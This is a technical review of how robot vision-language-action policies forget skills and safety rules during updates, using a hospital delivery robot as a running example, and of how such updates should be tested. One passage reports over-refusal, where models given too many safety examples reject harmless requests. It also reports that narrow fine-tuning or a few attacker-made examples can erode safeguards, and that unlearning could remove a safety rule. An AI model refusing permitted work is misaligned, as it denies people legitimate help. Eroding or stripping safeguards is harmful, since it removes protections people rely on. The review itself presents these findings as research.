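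Zhu and colleagues write that real data causes more forgetting than earlier simulations showed, but the table only weakly supports this. Their losses without replay overlap with those in simulation. Their figures also count only the final test, which tends to give a higher loss if forgetting builds up over time. With replay, the real arms did at least as well as the simulated ones.

The two studies' buffer percentages measure different things. Liu and colleagues' 2% buffer holds 100 separate frames per task. Zhu and colleagues keep whole recordings at 30 frames a second, so one recording passes 100 frames in just over three seconds. Their smallest buffer produced a loss of 0.09, near the bottom of Liu and colleagues' range, but it probably holds more frames per task than Liu and colleagues' 2% buffer.

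On-policy learning without replay is attractive for the hospital because the developer wouldn't need old recordings of patients. But Hu and colleagues chose tasks at which the model already succeeded some of the time. If all eight attempts in a group fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing, so a robot that never stops for the red light wouldn't learn to stop. Most tasks also took 10,240 attempts. At half a minute each, that would be 85 hours of driving up to the Ward 4 doors, so the developer would have to do most of this training in simulation. A developer with a few hundred demonstrations should use replay, after checking the old recordings for anything the new rule forbids.

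### The scale behind the robot's commands

Replay can fail because of a preprocessing step that is easy to overlook. Before training, the software rescales each part of an action, such as wheel speed or the angle of a joint, to a range of roughly −1 to 1. This is action normalisation:

ã = 2 (a − q₁) / (q₉₉ − q₁) − 1

Here a is the physical value, and q₁ and q₉₉ are the values that 1% and 99% of the data fall below. While the robot is operating, the software reverses the formula to turn the policy's output back into a movement.

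Suppose the delivery robot's original recordings cover speeds from 0 to 1 m/s, and the software maps this range onto model outputs from -1 to 1. An output of 0.5 then means 0.75 m/s. If engineers fine-tune the model on recordings of slow driving near people, with speeds from 0 to 0.4 m/s, and the software recalculates the range, the same output means 0.3 m/s. Every old skill then runs at 40% of its former speed until training corrects it, which an observer might mistake for forgetting.

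Zhu and colleagues tried three ways of setting the range and got the best results by keeping the first task's range throughout. A few months later, the same group reported in *FAN* (Hong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) that these results depended heavily on task order. When they repeated the experiments with the tasks in a different order, the final average fell from 97.2 to 45.7 for the single-arm tasks and from 97.2 to 68.0 for the two-armed ones. The new single-arm order started with pressing a button, which needs only small movements in some joints. On a scale based on those movements, later tasks needed values up to 12 times larger than on a well-chosen scale.

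Their solution is to choose the range before any of the tasks arrive. They steered the robot through eight calibration recordings that covered the kinds of movement it would probably need, calculated the range once and never changed it. These are the averages over four sequences of tasks, all with replay:

| Source of the range | Final average | BWT |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's own data | 62.0 | −6.3 |
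| First task, kept throughout | 77.0 | +0.4 |
| Own data in training, first task's range in use | 25.9 | −1.4 |
| Recalculated after every task | 59.0 | −22.7 |
| Eight calibration recordings, kept throughout | 95.3 | +0.1 |

The third row shows why BWT is not enough by itself. The robot forgot almost nothing because it had learned so little. A very wide range can also hurt performance. When the researchers made the calibrated range 2.5 times as wide, the final average dropped by about 24 points in both sequences they tested, because a wider range turns a small error in the policy's output into a larger error in the movement.

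A supplier that updates a working robot should keep the existing range and check that the new movements fit inside it. If they don't fit, changing the range affects every skill, even those unrelated to the update.

Zhu and colleagues write that the two simulation studies calculated the normalisation range from all the tasks in advance. A developer cannot do this in practice, because the future tasks don't exist yet. Neither paper describes the calculation, so the claim is hard to check. If it is true, the simulations skipped a problem that can ruin an update on a real robot.

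It would not overturn their main findings, though. Liu and colleagues compared replay with sequential training on the same tasks, and a shared range could not easily explain a difference between −0.007 and 0.696. The tasks within a LIBERO set also use the same robot and often similar movements, so knowing the later tasks should change the range less than it would for Zhu and colleagues' tasks. And the calibration method achieves good results on real arms without any future data.

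A second objection is that the VLAs' pretraining data may have included the benchmark tasks, so skills they seem to retain from later training may actually come from pretraining. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't the full explanation. They tested a version of Pi0 that started from a pretrained vision-language model but had no pretraining on robot data. With the larger buffer, its average NBT was 0.016 and its success rate was 0.899, slightly higher than the success rate of the version pretrained on robot data.

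### The old policy as a teacher

Replay protects the situations in the buffer better than the ones outside it. In *Beyond Expert Replay*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught a simulated robot to put a bowl on a stove and then to put it on a cabinet, with 100 old frames in the buffer. Before training on the second task, the robot succeeded at the first in 43 of 50 trials with one random seed and 39 of 50 with another. After that training, when given the original instruction to use the stove, it put the bowl on the cabinet in 47 and 49 of 50 trials.

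Chen and colleagues call this instruction takeover. It is more worrying than an ordinary failure because the robot does the wrong job competently. At the hospital, a robot trained to wait at the Ward 4 doors might go there and wait even when a nurse sends it to Ward 3.

Using the stored frames more often didn't solve the problem. During training on the second task, the policy's outputs changed 22 times as much on unstored frames as on stored ones with one seed, and 68 times as much with the other. *Continually Evolving Skill Knowledge in Vision Language Action Model* (2025) also notes that replaying only a small part of the old data often causes predictions on earlier tasks to drift.

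Chen and colleagues address this by using the old policy as a teacher. Before each new task, the software saves a frozen copy of the policy. It then pairs images from the new task with old instructions, records what the copy would do, and trains the new policy to respond the same way. This covers many more combinations of image and instruction without extra recordings of old tasks. They report higher success and less forgetting than with replay alone, both in simulation and on a real robot, but acknowledge that the teacher's responses may be wrong. A teacher saved before the isolation rule was introduced would also not have learned to stop for the lamp.

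*CIDER* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning on a real robot. People corrected the robot while it practised six short tasks, including plugging in connectors and closing a phone box. For the old tasks, the software stored the robot's observations and the actions the earlier policy would have taken. Training alternated between improving performance on the new task and matching those stored actions. Each task took 10 to 20 minutes to learn, and the final policy succeeded in all 100 trials of each task.

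All the methods they compared it with forgot at least one task. Fine-tuning failed both with EWC and with replay, though replay helped slightly. Replay succeeded in the other studies, where the policy copied the old actions directly. Here, the reinforcement learner stored the old data in its memory and used it mainly to estimate which actions lead to rewards, which does less to preserve the old behaviour.

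The result also shows that reinforcement learning alone doesn't prevent forgetting. Li and colleagues' learner reuses stored experience, including human corrections, so it lacks the gradual on-policy learning that Hu and colleagues found essential. The six tasks were short and looked quite different from one another. A corridor that looks the same apart from one small lamp would be a much harder test. Li and colleagues leave longer tasks and more ambiguous instructions as open questions.

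### Skills that come back after brief retraining

A robot that scores poorly on a skill after an update may still retain some of it. Liu and colleagues took the vision and language part of Pi0 after it had been trained on another task and retrained the model on the earlier one. It regained its previous best score in 6.2 to 10.5% of the original training steps, depending on the task set, or about 620 to 1,050 steps at 10,000 steps per task. A small policy trained from scratch needed 33 to 187%, and on three of the four task sets it took longer to relearn the tasks than to learn them the first time.

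The researchers conclude that the pretrained model had kept much of the relevant knowledge but lost the ability to use it. To locate the damage, they also combined parts of the model from before and after the new task. Both the vision and language part and the part that produces actions contributed, but replacing the first with its newer version did more harm. The model's new representation of the scene no longer matched what the action part had learned. *Information-Theoretic Constraints for Continual Vision-Language-Action Alignment* (2026) likewise identifies damage to the links between vision, language and action as a key cause of forgetting.

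For a hospital, this makes losing a skill less serious. If the updated robot misses the lift door, the supplier may be able to restore the skill in a tenth of the original training time. But the retraining used the full original dataset for the task, far more than a replay buffer usually holds. The experiment also measured recovery after only one later task, and it didn't test whether the new task still worked afterwards. Retraining the robot on the lift without any Ward 4 examples could well make it forget the isolation rule, so the engineers would have to include examples of both the lift and Ward 4. If the supplier has deleted its lift recordings, someone will have to make new ones before the repair can start.

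## Training a rule into the policy and keeping it there

A lost rule is harder to notice than a lost skill. A robot that forgets "do not carry hot drinks over a person" still delivers the drink, so its success rate stays the same.

### Demonstrations, penalties and limits

The most direct way to train the drinks rule into the policy is to record operators steering the robot's arm around the bed and fine-tune on those recordings. Some recordings should show cases where the rule doesn't apply, such as an empty bed, or the robot may learn to avoid beds altogether. But copying teaches the policy little about correcting mistakes. If the operators never let the cup drift over a patient, the recordings don't show how to bring it back.

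With reinforcement learning, the robot can learn from its own mistakes, preferably in simulation. Engineers define a cost c, for example 1 for every second that a hot drink is above a person, and subtract it from the task reward r:

r_new = r − βc

The penalty weight β determines how much reward a violation cancels. Suppose a shortcut across the bed takes two seconds, with a penalty of β points per second, and earns 3 extra points for speed. The shortcut still raises the robot's total score at β = 1 but lowers it at β = 2. With a very large β, the robot may score best by never picking up a cup, since every delivery carries some risk of a violation.

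In constrained reinforcement learning, the engineers set a limit on the cost instead. Training looks for the weights θ that

maximise J_r(θ) subject to J_c(θ) ≤ b

where J_r is the expected total reward in an episode (one attempt at a task), J_c is the expected total cost and b is the limit. A common way to solve this is to use a penalty weight λ that the software adjusts as training goes on:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c(θ) − b))

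While violations exceed the limit, the penalty weight λ rises and each violation is penalized more heavily. Once violations drop below the limit, λ falls and the task reward counts for more. The engineers decide how much violation to accept and don't have to guess the right penalty.

The limit applies to the average over many episodes, so it guarantees nothing about any single delivery. With b = 0.05, a robot satisfies the limit if it holds a hot drink over a patient for one second in 5 deliveries out of 100. It also does so if it holds the drink there for five seconds in one delivery and never in the other 99. If an episode with a violation always has a total cost C of at least 1, then

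P(C ≥ 1) ≤ E[C] ≤ b

so a limit of 0.05 allows violations in at most 5% of deliveries. A limit of 1 or more allows a violation in every delivery. Setting b to zero would exclude violations in principle, but the software can only estimate the average from a finite number of episodes, and the real ward may differ from the simulated one.

### Safety training in VLAs

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, used constrained reinforcement learning on a policy that had learned household tasks by imitation. In simulated homes, a mobile robot had to find an object, pick one up, or find one and then pick it up. Violations such as hitting a wall, knocking over fragile items or touching a hot stove added to the cost. The table gives the success rate and the average cost per episode:

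| Training | Find | Pick up | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| Task reward minus a penalty | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
| Constrained | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

Constrained training had the lowest cost and the highest success on every task. The researchers also tried several fixed penalties and report that none that met the cost limit reached the same success rate. Their headline figure is an 83.58% reduction in cost compared with training on task reward alone. This matches the reduction in the total cost of the three tasks, so it mostly reflects the hardest task.

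The limits were not strict, though. The researchers set each one at 20% of the cost the robot incurred when trained for task reward alone. For finding an object, that is about 2.3 per episode, so a robot that hit something twice on every trip would comply. The average cost of finding an object also exceeded the limit in homes that looked different, ranging from 2.5 to 3.2 across tests with new colours, lighting, materials, or all three at once.

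When the researchers trained the robot in simple one-room scenes without the deliberately dangerous features, its cost on the finding task was 5.0 instead of 1.9. The hospital's simulator should therefore contain plenty of patients in the way of the cup. When the researchers gave the robot impossible tasks, the constrained policy had an average cost of 2.2, compared with 71.7 for the policy trained on task reward alone, which kept colliding with things while making no progress.

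Later methods try to make this training more efficient and stricter. *SafeDojo* (2026) predicts future safety costs with a learned video model, so the policy can learn that an action is dangerous without the robot performing it. In *ShieldVLA* (2026), the policy pursues the task reward only in states that a learned critic rates as safe, and practises recovery near unsafe ones. The paper reports a 57% lower average safety cost than SafeVLA. However, ShieldVLA's safety scores come from a vision-language model, and Tabbara and colleagues found such models too unreliable to label violations in their simulator. None of these methods makes a violation impossible, which is why *VLSA* argues for a runtime filter.

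### What happens to a rule when training continues

A robot that obeys a rule at release may have to learn new tasks later. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control*, studied this with two simulated running robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. The robots earned reward mainly for distance but had to stay below a speed limit, so the rule and the reward conflicted. After every million training steps, a robot lost some of its legs or got them back, while the speed limit stayed the same.

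The researchers compared three learners. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) makes small updates that are meant to keep the expected cost below a limit. The second combines a standard reinforcement-learning method with EWC, which protects weights that mattered for earlier tasks. (The abstract calls this online EWC, but they kept separate importance values for every task, as in the ordinary version.) Safe EWC, their proposed remedy, is the second learner with its reward changed from r to r − 5c, where c is the cost. They chose the 5 by dividing the highest reward by the highest cost, so that reward and cost would count about equally.

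These are the results for the intact robots, averaged over five random seeds:

| Robot and learner | Total cost during training | Performance lost on return to this body | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, CPO | 787 | 46.6% | 2,034 |
| HalfCheetah, EWC | 25,044 | 26.1% | 4,690 |
| HalfCheetah, Safe EWC | 680 | 19.6% | 2,693 |
| Ant, CPO | 874 | 15.1% | 2,901 |
| Ant, EWC | 11,543 | −402% | 3,973 |
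| Ant, Safe EWC | 323 | −507% | 2,881 |

The negative percentages mean that the Ant ran better after it regained its legs than before it lost them, because it was still learning to run. Robots trained with CPO mostly kept to the speed limit but forgot how to run well, while those trained with EWC retained more but did not keep to the limit. Safe EWC did well on both, though the HalfCheetah without its back leg still lost 62% of its earlier performance.

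The result for plain EWC is weaker evidence against the method than it seems. The reward contained no penalty for speeding, so the policy had no speeding rule to forget. The experiment shows that protecting old skills doesn't add a rule that the training left out.

A follow-up, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the hospital's question. It compared eight learners and added a simulated robot arm. The arm had to close a tap, push a button and shut a drawer, then do all three again, each time without tipping a coffee mug that stood in the way. When the task changed from the tap to the button, CPO's violations jumped, although the rule about the mug had not changed.

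The researchers conclude that CPO catastrophically forgets the constraint when the reward changes. The first jump in violations could instead be a failure to generalise, since the arm may have learned to avoid the mug only on its way to the tap. But violations jumped again in the second round, when the arm had already practised the button task next to the mug, which makes forgetting plausible.

Safe EWC avoided the jumps but completed only 14% of the arm tasks, compared with 85% for CPO. An arm that seldom reaches the button has fewer chances to knock over a mug, so the absence of jumps is weak evidence that Safe EWC retained the rule. Results also varied widely between seeds, with CPO's total cost averaging 68,818 with a standard deviation of 92,071.

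*Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on a real KUKA industrial arm. In simulation, the arm learned to reach four targets without turning its joints past a safety limit. It then continued training on the real arm, one target at a time. The software trained only to reduce violations of the limit when they were too high, and only for reward when they were comfortably low. In between, it combined the gradients for both goals, removing the part of each that conflicted with the other.

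When the researchers dropped the safety cost after the simulation stage, the arm sped up, overshot its targets, hit its joint limits and didn't recover. This happened even when EWC held the weights close to those of the policy trained with the safety cost. When the researchers kept the cost, the arm stayed within its safety limits on average. With both the cost and EWC, it also performed well on targets it wasn't currently practising, although it adapted more slowly.

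The same method raised grasping success on the real arm from 20% to 60%. Those percentages come from five seeds and could reflect a rise from one success in five to three in five, so they are little evidence about reliability. The finding about the dropped safety cost matters more to the hospital. A developer who teaches the delivery robot a new skill should keep the drinks rule in the training objective, even if the skill doesn't involve drinks.

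### The missing measurement

The decisive experiment for VLAs would be to train a rule into one, measure how often it follows the rule, fine-tune it on an unrelated task with no examples of the rule, and measure compliance again in the same situations. No published study appears to have done this. SafeVLA's main experiments end when the safety training ends. Coursey and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, and their safe learners received the cost signal throughout. Josifovski and colleagues' arm used a network with two layers of 64 units, far smaller than any VLA.

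Indirect evidence suggests that later training could damage a rule in a VLA. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compared OpenVLA with the vision-language model it was built from. Training on robot actions had sharply reduced the model's ability to recognise traffic signs, arrows and public-information signs, which are common triggers for site rules. The model could still recognise colours, probably because the tasks in robot recordings often depend on colour. If this holds for other VLAs, a policy is more likely to keep recognising a red lamp than a "no entry" sign.

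*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) describes an analogous problem in language models, where fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests, and treats this as a form of forgetting. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which as few as ten examples designed by an attacker broke a model's safeguards. Adding safety examples to the new data can help, but *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that too many made models reject harmless requests, which resembles a robot over-applying a rule. The idea that a VLA's rules about movement would behave like a language model's refusals is inferred rather than measured.

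### Learning social norms

Some robots learn norms that nobody has written down. In *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020), the humanoid robot Pepper learned to recognise kinds of places and asked a person which norms applied in each. *Mind Your Manners!* (2020) collected people's ratings of robot actions in simulated household scenes and treated learning those ratings as a continual-learning problem.

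*Mind the Context* (Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) extended this to six indoor places, which a network learned one after another. Vacuuming may be fine in a living room full of people but not in a meeting. The network therefore receives two versions of each picture, one showing only the people, animals and robots and the other only the surroundings. It rates nine actions, such as mopping or starting a conversation. Half of the training examples come from earlier places.

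*Informing Socially Appropriate Robot Behaviour under Data Distribution Shifts using Continual Learning* (Karpiński, 2025), the thesis behind this work, reports almost no forgetting. The final network was statistically as accurate as one trained on all six places at once. Its typical error was 0.777, compared with 1.038 and 1.832 for two earlier methods. However, the network had not learned the norms very well to begin with. The correlation between its ratings and people's was only 0.285, which corresponds to about 8% of the variation. It also only rated pictures and didn't control a robot.

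Replay suited this problem because the old ratings stayed correct. Vacuuming a living room is just as acceptable after the robot has seen an office. The Ward 4 rule is different because it changes the right action in a corridor the robot already knows.

### Old recordings that break the new rule

Replay preserves whatever is in the buffer, including behaviour that the hospital has since banned. If 20% of training examples come from storage and 30% of the stored episodes break the new rule, then

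0.2 × 0.3 = 6%

of the examples teach the violation. (The share is lower if only part of each episode shows it.) That sounds small, but most of the other 94% may have nothing to do with the rule. Suppose another 8% of the examples show the robot waiting correctly at the red light. Among all the examples in which the light is on and no nurse has called, 6 out of 14, or 43%, then show it driving in. A policy that copies its data would get very mixed instructions at the Ward 4 doors.

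Methods that store no recordings, such as EWC, have the same problem. EWC would protect the weights that make the robot drive in. Coursey and colleagues tried a version that divides each example's contribution to a weight's importance by one plus that example's cost, so weights that matter mostly in violations are free to change. This barely reduced violations compared with plain EWC. Freeing those weights wasn't enough because the reward still didn't favor different behavior.

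The engineers can deal with the old recordings in three ways.

*Filtering* means removing the episodes that break the rule. If the logs include the robot's position, the state of the lamp and any nurse's call, a short program can find those episodes. If they don't, somebody has to watch the recordings, and a thousand two-minute recordings take about 33 hours at normal speed. Cutting only the stretch from the Ward 4 doors onwards is better than deleting whole episodes.

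*Relabelling* means keeping the pictures but changing the recorded action, for example from "drive on" to "stop". This takes little work and works well for the approach to the doors. It works badly after that, because the recording continues down the corridor, while a robot following the new rule would still be outside. The engineers would have to cut the rest of the recording and find other examples of waiting. Relabelling is easier in reinforcement learning, since the software can recalculate the penalty for every stored step under the new rule.

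*Re-recording* gives the cleanest data and takes the most work. Two hundred new three-minute recordings take ten hours of driving, plus time to reset the robot, and they require the use of a busy corridor. The operators should record the same approach with the light on and with it off, so that the light is the main difference between the recordings. Otherwise the policy might learn to stop for something else, such as the time of day.

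A sensible compromise would be to cut the violations out of the old recordings, relabel the approaches to the doors, and record a few dozen new pairs. The engineers should keep enough examples of permitted entry, or the robot may learn that Ward 4 is always closed.

### Whether the old habit can return

Cleaning the recordings stops the robot from practising the forbidden behaviour, but the policy may retain it. Unlearning methods try to remove it directly. *VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) divides the data into behaviour to forget, behaviour to keep, and similar-looking cases that must stay intact. For Ward 4, the behaviour to forget would be driving in while the light is on, the behaviour to keep would be all other deliveries, and the similar-looking case would be driving in while the light is off. Training increases the policy's error on the behaviour to forget and keeps its behaviour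 on the other two groups close to the original. The method changes selected layers in the vision, language and action parts of the model, because changing only one part left more of the unwanted behaviour.

The researchers also checked whether the behaviour came back after quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model can run on a smaller computer. These are the results for OpenVLA on a collection of real-robot data:

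| Unlearning method | Task success | Violations | Violations at 8 bits | Violations at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only increase the error on unwanted behaviour | 40% | 5% | 12% | 16% |
| NPO, a preference-based method | 74% | 8% | 10% | 13% |
| SalUn, which changes only the most important weights | 71% | 12% | 8% | 10% |
| VLA-Forget | 78% | 5% | 6% | 8% |

Quantising to 4 bits, without any further training, more than tripled violations with the crudest method, probably because unlearning had changed many weights only slightly and rounding erased those changes. VLA-Forget was much more stable. Its violations rose from 5% to 8%, which is close to the usual variation of 1 to 3 points between seeds. SalUn's violations fell after quantisation, although its other forgetting score got worse. The fall in violations doesn't fit the researchers' account that quantisation weakens forgetting with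 every method.

Ranjan and Polyzou leave open whether their method removes the underlying knowledge or only suppresses the behaviour, and they did not test it on real robots. They also warn that somebody could use the same technique to remove a safety rule.

They didn't test whether the behaviour returns when the robot later learns another task, so we can only infer the answer from other experiments. Pi0 regained forgotten skills with about a tenth of the original training, and a forbidden habit could plausibly return just as quickly if the old examples reappeared. In Zhu, Hong and colleagues' experiments with real robot arms, two stored recordings per task were enough to preserve skills, so a few overlooked recordings of the robot driving past the red light might preserve that habit too.

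## Testing the updated robot before release

Suppose the updated delivery robot drives up to the Ward 4 doors ten times with the red light on and waits outside each time. This is weak evidence that the update worked, because a robot with a 10% chance of breaking the rule on each visit would pass the same test about 35% of the time, and a robot that never entered Ward 4 would always pass.

### Five groups of trials

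A useful test plan includes situations where the robot should obey the new rule and situations where it should ignore it.

| Group | Example at the hospital | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The rule applies | Light on, no call | Waits outside |
| The rule nearly applies | Light off, or light on but the delivery is for Ward 3 | Carries on |
| An exception holds | Light on, and a nurse called this robot a minute ago | Enters |
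| Old tasks | Using the lift, docking, delivering to other wards | Works as well as before |
| Old rules | Giving way to beds, slowing down near people | Obeys as reliably as before |

The near misses should resemble the real trigger as closely as possible. A red exit sign or the lamp's reflection in a window is a better test than an empty car park. The tests should also include near misses for the exceptions, such as a call that is three minutes old or a call to a different robot.

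Faults can also appear only when certain settings occur together. Three states of the lamp (on, off, no reading), four kinds of call, two loads, three kinds of corridor lighting, three wordings of the instruction, and a bed in the way or not give 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 432 combinations. A well-chosen set of about 20 trials can include every pair of settings at least once, which is enough to expose a fault that two settings always cause together. The engineers should add the dangerous three-way combinations by hand, such as urgent medicine, a lit lamp and an expired call.

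Testing the robot on one version of each change isn't enough. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 policies in simulation with eight kinds of change, each in two versions. The same policy's success rate could differ by up to 36.4 percentage points between two versions of the same kind of change. Policies also had different weaknesses. Sensor noise reduced one policy's success rate from 43.4% to 0.3%, while another policy was most sensitive to a shifted camera. The hospital therefore can't rely on tests of a different robot to identify which conditions will be difficult for its own.

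The robots may also differ in hardware. Gao and colleagues warn that a fleet's average performance can improve even when robots with one version of a gripper get worse. If half of the hospital's robots have an older camera mount, the test should include both kinds.

Testing only the part that changed is also risky. In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) split simulated tasks into phases, such as reaching and grasping, with a separate learned module for each, and replaced one module at a time. On a task in which two arms put a peg in a hole, including or leaving out the one strong module changed whole-task success by up to 52 points. Measuring how differently the modules behaved did not show which one mattered.

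One method tests the new module by itself and runs the whole task only when the result is close. In a trial of 48 updates, it made the right decision on 81.25%, compared with 75% for rerunning the whole task every time, and it needed half as much testing. The difference is only three updates, and both methods got at least nine wrong. The engineers could use this method to reject weak candidates early, but they should test the final version on complete deliveries.

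### A light that changes midway

Most tests don't change the scene once the robot has started, but the lamp can come on when the robot is two metres from the doors. Zhang, Jin and colleagues built their benchmark around such changes. They ran each of 8,000 simulated cases twice, with identical movements up to a certain moment. One run then continued undisturbed, while in the other something changed, such as the position of the target or the camera. Any difference in the outcome therefore came from the change.

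All 14 policies did worse after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. The best policy's success rate fell from 80.3% to 66.9%. It failed 1,336 cases that it had completed without the change, and completed 264 that it had previously failed. Letting policies look at the scene more often did not eliminate the drop. These were manipulation tasks and none involved a rule, but the results suggest that a robot that stops for a lamp already lit on its approach may not stop for one that lights up later.

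The benchmark also recorded whether each run got far enough for the change to happen, and between 87.7% and 96.6% did, depending on the policy. The hospital needs the same record, because a robot that gets stuck in the lift hasn't obeyed the isolation rule. Only trials in which the robot reaches the doors should count towards compliance.

LIBERO-MAX never reverses a change, but the light at Ward 4 goes on and off, so a robot there may stop correctly and then start too soon. The engineers should therefore run trials where the light goes off and comes straight back on, where a call expires while the robot is at the doors, and where nothing happens for a long time.

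Trials of long waits need to run for the full wait, because the planner could wrongly return "go" at any call. With a call every five seconds and an independent 0.1% chance of error at each, the robot would drive in during 11.3% of ten-minute waits. A trial that ended 30 seconds after the robot stopped would catch the fault only 0.6% of the time.

### How many trials are enough

If a robot breaks a rule with probability p on each visit, the chance of n clean visits in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below some limit, the engineers need enough clean trials to make that chance less than 5% at the limit:

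n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 10% takes 29 trials without a violation. A limit of 5% takes 59, 1% takes 299 and 0.1% takes 2,995. Robotics experiments are usually much smaller. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) gives 10 to 60 trials as the usual range. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that 10 to 20 real trials per condition, without confidence intervals, are typical for robot hands. Twenty trials without a violation only show, at the same confidence level, that the violation rate is below about 14%.

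Even a 1% violation rate may be too high. At that rate, a robot that faces a red light twice a day would commit about seven violations a year. The test also fails some good robots. A robot with a true violation rate of 0.1% has about a 26% chance of failing by breaking the rule at least once in 299 trials.

The formula assumes independent trials. If the robot misses the lamp only in low winter sun, 299 runs on a cloudy day will all succeed but prove very little. The engineers should spread the trials over different days, robots and loads, in roughly the proportions they expect in deployment.

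Comparing two versions takes more trials than checking for violations. To tell a success rate p₁ from p₂ with a two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power), each version needs approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a drop in success rate from 95% to 90% requires 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 trials per version. With 50 trials per version, the new version's success rate would have to fall from 95% to about 75% for the test to have the same chance of detecting the drop.

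Testing many tasks creates the opposite problem. Suppose the update has changed nothing, and the engineers test 20 independent tasks at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Testers could use a stricter significance level of 0.25% for each task, which brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5%. But detecting a drop in success rate from 95% to 90% then takes about 820 trials per version. They could use fewer trials by repeating any test that raises an alarm, with fresh trials, and acting only if the alarm recurs. An unchanged task has a 0.25% chance of raising an alarm both times. However, a real drop must also be detected twice, so the chance of catching it falls from 80% to 64%. For skills whose failure could hurt someone, it is better to investigate the first alarm.

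### Stopping early and pairing trials

Engineers who have run 50 trials without a clear result can't run 20 more and repeat an ordinary statistical test, because each extra look at the data is another chance for a false alarm. Testing at five evenly spaced points, each time at the 5% level, raises the overall false-alarm rate to about 14%.

Sequential tests solve this by accounting for repeated checks of the data from the start. STEP, a method from Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, works on pass/fail results. After each pair of trials, testers either conclude that one version is better or collect more data, up to a maximum set in advance. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

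N-SCORE, from Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, also handles partial scores, and its arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand. To look for a drop, the engineers start with an evidence score X of 1. After each pair of trials they calculate

X ← X × [1 + ξ(r_old − r_new)]

where r is the result of each version's trial, between 0 and 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen before that pair of trials. With ξ = 0.5, X grows by half whenever only the old version succeeds, and halves whenever only the new one does. The engineers stop and declare a drop when X reaches 20. If the new version is really no worse, X doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. They can therefore check after every pair. Eight pairs in a row in which only the old version succeeds would be enough.

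In five real-robot comparisons with a total budget of 500 trials, STEP with pass/fail results used 376 trials and settled two comparisons, while N-SCORE with partial scores used 286 and settled four. The number of trials saved depends on the budget, which the researchers call arbitrary, and on how different the versions are. If two versions are nearly identical, either test will usually use its full budget. N-SCORE with partial scores also compares average progress, which may differ from how often the robot finishes the job.

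Pairing makes better use of each trial. The engineers start both versions from the same position, with the same load and lighting, and count only the pairs in which one version succeeded and the other failed. If the update made no difference, each of these pairs is equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test, which Qin and colleagues and Zhang, Jin and colleagues both used, measures how unlikely the observed split would be in that case. Suppose that in 100 pairs both versions succeed in 80, only the old one in 12, only the new one in 3, and neither in 5. An exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.035. An unpaired exact test on the same totals, 92 successes against 83, gives about 0.09.

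The person scoring the trials should not know which version is running, because someone who helped build the update may be more lenient when the robot stops with its bumper over the line. For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute ran blind comparisons in random order, both on real robots and in simulation.

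### Showing that old skills have not got worse

To check that the robot has kept its old skills, engineers need a non-inferiority test. Before testing, they set a margin, the largest drop in performance they would accept. The new version passes only if the data rule out a larger drop with 95% confidence. Finding no drop isn't enough, because a test with five trials, for example, will hardly ever detect one.

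If both versions really succeed 95% of the time, an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 5 points takes about

(1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.05² ≈ 235 trials per version

Checking that a skill's success rate has not dropped by more than a margin of 10 points takes about 60 trials. The engineers have to set the margin before testing, because once they have seen a 7-point drop, they may persuade themselves that 8 points would be acceptable. If each unchanged skill has an 80% chance of passing, 20 unchanged skills would all pass only about 1% of the time. The engineers will therefore need more trials per skill, or wider margins for the skills that matter less.

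No published robotics study appears to have used a formal non-inferiority test for a policy update. The closest is ROBO-COP, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*. It retrains a policy on the robot's own successful movements and tries out each candidate over up to 25 attempts at the task. It keeps the candidate only if

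- task success is no more than 10 points below the old version's recent rate,
- each skill from an earlier update finishes no more than 10 points less often than before, and
- a language model that reviews the records agrees that the new skills work.

This procedure rejected 5 of 12 candidates in simulation. On new trials, ROBO-COP reached 73.8% success, compared with 65.8% for a system that installed every retrained policy without checking and 64.8% for a system that never retrained.

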